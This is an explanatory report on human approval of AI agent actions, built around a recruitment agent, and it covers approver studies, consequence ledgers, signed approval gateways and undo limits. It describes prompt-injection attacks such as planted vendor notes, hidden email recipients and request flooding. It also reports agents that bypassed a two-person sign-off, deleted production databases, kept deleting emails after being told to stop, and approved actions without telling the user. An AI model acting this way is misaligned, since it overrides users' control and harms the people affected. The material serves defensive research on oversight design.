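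The evidence mostly supports the effectiveness reading, though it doesn't quite match the argument. That reading emphasises what the approver cannot see, and Li and colleagues found that approvers very rarely noticed manipulation when the agent's output looked normal. But Anthropic's testers and Yan's participants could see the problem in the request and often approved it anyway. Even if a provider fixed the recruiter's screen by displaying the planted text, few recruiters might act on it.

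The middle position gains the most, because limits outside the model work whether or not anyone is paying attention. But it still includes an approval step, which adds almost nothing if approvers catch only 5 per cent of what the other safeguards miss. Yan's results suggest that reducing the number of requests may not be enough to change this.

None of these experiments tested trained recruiters, loan officers or nurses on manipulated requests in their own work. The occupations Li and colleagues list include 24 healthcare workers and no recruiters. The knee-scan experiment that Bauer cites used trained clinicians, but nobody was attacking their system. A real recruiter might do better than a volunteer, because they know what a good accountant's CV looks like and may have to work with whoever gets the job. But they would also meet a manipulated batch perhaps once in several years, which would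 probably make them do worse.

Until somebody runs that experiment, a provider has only figures from other settings, and they aren't encouraging. In the earlier example with GPT-5.6 Sol, the software company needed approvers to catch 87 per cent of successful attacks to limit displaced applicants to one per 10,000. If approvers caught 13.6 per cent, as in Anthropic's test, the company would expect 6.5 displaced applicants per 10,000. If they caught 59.6 per cent, as in Yan's best group, it would expect about 3. Among these tests of approval requests, the only result above 87 per cent comes from the browser game, where players caught 88.3 per cent of the obviously destructive commands after the game had warned them to look.

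## Whether better approval requests and working overrides close the gap

The approvers in most of those experiments saw ordinary requests, so a better screen might help them catch more. An experiment from November 2026 that varied only the screen suggests that it would, though not enough to reach the 87 per cent that the software company in the earlier example needed.

### Four screens for the same decision

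*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) starts with an approval request that looks harmless on its own. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, but the harm comes from what the agent put in the file several steps earlier, which an ordinary approval request leaves out.

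The experiment had 80 unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, who each used one of four screens. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them on malicious requests, for 960 decisions in total. The plain prompt gave a short description of the action. The detailed prompt added the exact tool, file and recipient. The log added the user's original instruction and every earlier step in time order. The ledger contained the same facts as the log but organised them around the consequence of approving.

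| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0 per cent | 91.7 per cent | 16.3 seconds |
| Detailed prompt | 43.3 per cent | 90.0 per cent | 23.4 seconds |
| Log | 32.5 per cent | 87.5 per cent | 38.6 seconds |
| Ledger | 24.2 per cent | 85.8 per cent | 33.2 seconds |

The ledger follows four design principles:

- Restate the user's instruction word for word, so that the reviewer doesn't have to remember it.
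- Show the exact action that will run, taken from a monitor's record and not from the agent's description, and check it again if any detail changes after the review.
- Combine the pending action and the earlier steps into one statement of the consequence, such as that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor.
- Link that statement to the events that support it, and show missing evidence as missing.

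The ledger does not say whether the action breaks the user's instruction, so the reviewer still has to make that judgement.

People with the ledger also refused more legitimate requests, so some of the improvement could be general wariness. But wariness alone, at that rate of refusing legitimate requests, would have cut unsafe approvals only to about 43 per cent. The further fall to 24.2 per cent reflects a better ability to tell unsafe requests from legitimate ones. The signal detection measure of that ability, d′, rose from about 1.3 to 1.8.

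Most of the gain came from giving people the facts at all, and the further gain from reorganising them is uncertain. After adjustment, the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95 per cent credible interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. An interval this wide isn't surprising with 20 people per screen. The ledger didn't help when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. In those cases, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

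The ledger would probably not help the recruiter much either. The monitor behind it tracks where each file came from, and anything the agent writes inherits the origins of everything that went into it. If the recruitment agent reads all 180 applications together, the ledger would list all 180 as sources for every score, whether or not the batch was manipulated. If the agent is supposed to score each application separately, the ledger could show when a score draws on two applications, which is a real warning sign. The better screen therefore depends on the kind of limit that the middle position already requires.

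The ledger would be more useful if the employer had told the agent to send a payroll company only the new accountant's details, and planted text had led the agent to build the file from the whole applicant database. As in the invoice example, the approver could see the problem in the stated consequence.

### Blocking flagged actions

The volunteers saw consequence statements that the researchers had made sure were correct. To find out whether software could produce such statements, Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor without people, using agents built on two small open models. They compared a setting where every action ran with one where the software blocked any action that the monitor flagged as a violation or could not assess.

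Blocking cut the number of runs in which unsafe effects occurred from 52 of 120 (43.3 per cent) to 6 (5.0 per cent) for one agent, and from 58 to 7 for the other. With blocking, each agent completed four fewer of the 120 legitimate tasks. In a separate check, the monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations (89.2 per cent). It detected 86 per cent of violations spread over several steps when it could compare the action with the user's instruction, but only 38 per cent when it couldn't. A general warning about sensitive actions is therefore much less useful than a comparison with what the user asked for.

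The monitor also needs a complete record of what the agent did. When it had only part of the record and blocked everything it couldn't assess, the share of legitimate tasks completed fell to 76.7 per cent. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending those uncertain cases to a person, with a statement of the missing evidence. This fits Article 14(2), but Anthropic's testers refused only about 5 per cent of the dangerous commands that the company's automated check had missed. It is untested whether a statement of the missing evidence would improve that rate.

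### Binding the approval to the exact action

A good description gives little protection if the agent can change the action after the person approves it. European payment rules already address a version of this problem for remote payments. The authentication code must be linked to the amount and the payee, the payer must see both, and changing either invalidates the code.

In October 2026, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, applied the same idea to agents. They hold that an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent cannot produce the approval itself and the approval commits to exactly the action that runs. Their design puts a gateway on a separate machine between the agent and everything it can affect:

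1. The agent sends the gateway a proposed action, and the gateway converts it to a standard form that includes every detail.
2. The gateway computes a digest, a short code that changes if any of those details changes.
3. The user's phone displays a card that the gateway has written from the standard form. If the agent's own explanation appears at all, it is in a box marked untrusted.
4. The user approves, and the phone signs the digest.
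5. The gateway runs its own stored copy of the action. If the agent sends back a different version, nothing runs.

In simulated attacks, binding prevented changes made after approval. When an approval covered only a session, attackers could substitute a different action, reuse an old approval or extend it to a new recipient in every trial. With the full design, none of these attacks succeeded.

The trusted display helps when the agent lies about the action. Against a simulated approver that compared the display with the user's task, attacks succeeded 54 per cent of the time when the agent wrote the description and 3 per cent when the approver saw the gateway's card. Kodathala and colleagues also used 15 language models as approvers, which refused 30 per cent of attacks when they read the agent's description and 98 per cent when they read the card. In one example, the agent added a hidden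 second recipient to an email. All 15 models approved the email when they read the agent's description and refused it when they read the card.

The models also refused 16 per cent of harmless requests that resembled attacks, though they refused none of them when they relied on the agent's description. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test, because the cards contained placeholder text instead of real messages. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2 per cent.

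No people took part, so these results can't show how often a recruiter would read the card. One simulated approver believed the agent's explanation whenever it was visible, and attacks fooled it 54 per cent of the time even with the card. When the researchers removed the explanation, the rate fell to 5 per cent. That is a reason to delete the explanation from the recruiter's screen, even though a provider might say it helps the recruiter interpret the output, as Article 14(4)(c) requires. The language models did about equally well with or without the explanation, but the 303 people in the study by Li and colleagues rarely noticed manipulation when a compromised agent's output looked normal.

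For the recruiter, binding would guarantee that the 172 people on the screen are the 172 who receive rejections. It would also leave a signed record of the exact list, which is much better evidence in a dispute than "approved, 16:52", although it couldn't prove that the recruiter had read the list. But the two wrongly rejected candidates would still be on it. A trusted display corrects false descriptions of an action, and here the card would accurately describe rejections based on a manipulated shortlist.

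### What products do now

Approval steps are common, but most products don't have these protections. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent systems in use as of April. Of these, 15 ask for approval while the agent is running, 16 let users limit what it can reach, and 14 accept written rules. None let users label data as trusted or untrusted, which is the basis of the information-flow systems described earlier. They argue that users have to stay involved because only they know what they want, but that every current method either demands too much attention or protects too little.

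Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June for *How Agents Ask for Permission*. Users mostly had to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer they could barely see or control. Under the "Needs approval" setting, the Claude chatbot sometimes approved an action itself without telling the user. Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and found that none combined low user effort, formally defined rules and predictable enforcement. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

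Standard toolkits for building approval steps may leave out protections that developers expect. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten toolkits and could test eight for binding, meaning that the action carried out is the one approved. Three passed, one passed partly, and four let the action change after approval. The researchers could check seven for a limit on the number of requests. None had one, and five let an agent raise 20 requests in a single turn. By their reading, none of the toolkits produced an approval record that an outsider could verify. Developers can add these protections themselves, so the audit describes the toolkits' defaults, not every finished product. But a recruitment company that adds a toolkit's approval step and changes nothing else may not know which action its customers have approved.

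### A year of requests

Suppose the recruiters who use the agent handle 10,000 approval requests a year, 20 of which are manipulated. The table below shows roughly what would happen if they performed like the volunteers. The last column assumes that a second recruiter reviews every request the first one approves and that their mistakes are independent.

| | Plain prompt | Ledger | Plain prompt, two approvers |
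|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated requests approved | 11 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Honest requests refused | 832 | 1,414 | 1,594 |
| Review time | 45 hours | 92 hours | 87 hours |

The ledger would stop about six more attacks a year, but it would also lead to about 580 more wrong refusals and take 47 more hours of reviewing. The estimate of hours uses the median decision time as the average, so it is probably too low. For each extra attack stopped, there would be about 94 more wrong refusals and 7.6 more hours of reviewing. If a recruiter needs five minutes to sort out each wrong refusal, the total is about 15 hours per extra attack stopped, or €460 at the earlier figure of €30 an hour. Since each attack could cost the displaced candidates €20,000 between them, the ledger would be well worth the money if it worked as well on shortlists as it did on the study's requests, but it probably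 wouldn't.

The figure for two approvers is also too optimistic, because both recruiters would see the same false request. Suppose that half of the 20 manipulated requests fool everybody and the other half fool one person in ten. Each recruiter alone would approve 11 of the 20 (55 per cent), and both would still approve about 10. As with the face matches in Article 14(5), a second person adds much protection only if they have independent evidence to check.

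A two-person rule also has to apply to the agent. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access in December 2025. This let Kiro bypass the two-person sign-off normally required for changes to live systems, and the agent took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

### Why rare attacks may do better

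Half of the requests in the four-screen study were malicious, but in the yearly example only one in 500 is. People miss targets more often when the targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, July 2026), a meta-analysis of visual search experiments, cites miss rates that rose from 10 per cent to 30 or 40 per cent when researchers changed only how often the target appeared. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage-screening task in which reducing the share of bags with a target from 50 to 1 per cent quadrupled the miss rate. Training doesn't prevent this, since radiologists and airport screeners also miss rare targets more often.

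The main cause seems to be that people demand more evidence before reporting a target, not that they see less well. If recruiters kept the volunteers' d′ on each screen but, because attacks are rare, came to refuse only 2 per cent of honest requests, they would approve most of the 20 manipulated requests each year, about 16 with the plain prompt and 12 with the ledger. Wrong refusals would fall to about 200 a year with either screen.

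A second recruiter wouldn't necessarily solve this either. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) notes that errors caused by rarity don't average out across reviewers as random noise would. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce the effect of rarity, including having two people search together. Only one improved detection. It inserted short periods in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but it also increased false alarms.

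That complicates using planted test requests to keep recruiters alert. Several of the studies that Caruso and colleagues review found that feedback after every decision made people less willing to report rare targets, presumably because it mostly confirmed that nothing was there. A provider might do better to schedule occasional bursts of tests than to spread a few through the year, though bursts would be less useful for measuring everyday performance. This evidence comes from people looking at images, and nobody has shown that it carries over to approving an agent's requests, though the drop in refusals during Anthropic's sessions is consistent with the same effect.

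### Refusing and stopping

A refuse button gives the recruiter only the first of the four powers that clause 5.7 of the draft standard distinguishes, the power to disregard an output. Refusing prevents one action but doesn't repair the agent. If planted text has changed the agent's task, the agent can reword its request and submit it again.

Suppose the agent asks three times and the recruiter judges each request afresh. The chance of at least one approval is then 1 − 0.45³, or 91 per cent, at the plain prompt's rate and 56 per cent at the ledger's. Real people would probably become suspicious, but in tests of the gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built, flooding a simulated approver with requests still succeeded between 45 and 60 per cent of the time, even with limits on their number. A refusal for suspected manipulation should therefore also pause the agent and hold its other pending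 actions.

Stopping the agent may not work or may come too late. Wang, Zhu and colleagues analysed 695 reported incidents involving AI systems, from chatbots to autonomous agents. In 60 of them, people could see the failure but had no real chance to act before it took effect. In 42, an attempt to stop the system, override it or hand over to a person failed. In another 42, the people affected could not undo the harm or get it corrected. (Some incidents fall into more than one group, and the counts describe what was reported, not how often such failures happen.)

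One coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds, less time than the volunteers spent on a single plain prompt. Another agent kept deleting emails from a woman's inbox while she repeatedly told it from her phone to stop. It had deleted more than 200 by the time she reached her computer and ended the process. The safest stop button therefore cuts off the agent's access from outside.

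### Which actions can be undone

Reversal comes after the action has run, so it depends on what the action left behind. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring things exactly. Somebody must have saved the earlier state in full, the person undoing the action must be able to put it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. They sort actions into five classes, to which the recruitment agent's actions might belong as follows:

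| Class | What recovery takes | Recruitment example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Reading an application |
| Restorable | Putting back the saved state | Changing an applicant's status in a private database |
| Compensable | A further step with a known, limited cost | Booking an interview room that has a cancellation fee |
| Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Giving somebody access to the applicant database |
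| Irreversible | Impossible | Emailing a rejection |

They applied the classes to 536 tools that agents can use to operate other software. They rated 333 as having no effect and 115 as irreversible, which is 57 per cent of the tools that do have an effect. These are draft ratings made with AI assistance. When one of the two reviewed a sample, also with AI assistance, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and most of the others were more severe.

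An undo function can also destroy other people's work. In their tests, restoring a saved copy of a file erased a colleague's later edits every time. If the employer discovered the manipulated batch after a week and restored the database to its earlier state, it would lose any interview notes recruiters had added since. A more selective method removed the agent's change and kept the later edits when the two were in separate paragraphs, and left the decision to a person when they overlapped.

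For some actions, the best available remedy is a second action. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of sending a cancellation after a mistaken notification, and recommends clearly marking which effects an undo function can't reverse. Otherwise, a recruiter who clicked "undo rejections" might reasonably think the problem was solved, although the emails had already gone out.

### Delaying the action

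Protection has to come before an agent sends an email or takes another action that affects outsiders. *Parallax* (2026) describes software that saves the state of a file or database before an agent changes it, but recommends human approval for external actions that nobody can reverse. A delay between approval and execution lets a recruiter withdraw approval before the emails go out.

How much this helps depends on whether new information arrives in time. If signs of an attack turn up at random, after an average of τ days, the chance that they arrive during a delay of T days is

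1 − e^(−T/τ).

If it takes 30 days on average to discover an attack, a two-week delay catches about 37 per cent of the attacks that got past the recruiter. In the yearly example with the ledger, that would reduce the successful attacks from five to three. A 30-second "undo send" feature would catch almost none of them, although it would help a recruiter who had clicked the wrong button. The formula optimistically assumes that somebody eventually discovers every attack.

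Unlike the better screens, delaying the emails doesn't cause any wrong refusals, but the software that holds the emails has to be outside the agent's control, like the other limits.

Delay doesn't help once harm has happened. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that cancelling a call doesn't remove copied data, and that cancellation windows, message retraction and withdrawing access solve different problems. It also recommends that people affected by an agent's action be able to contest it without access to the organisation's own systems. The employer could put a reference number and a contact address in each rejection email, so that a strong candidate surprised by the result could ask a person to reread the application. If the post was still open, the employer could then interview the candidate. It might also discover a problem with the batch that the recruiter's screen hadn't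 shown.
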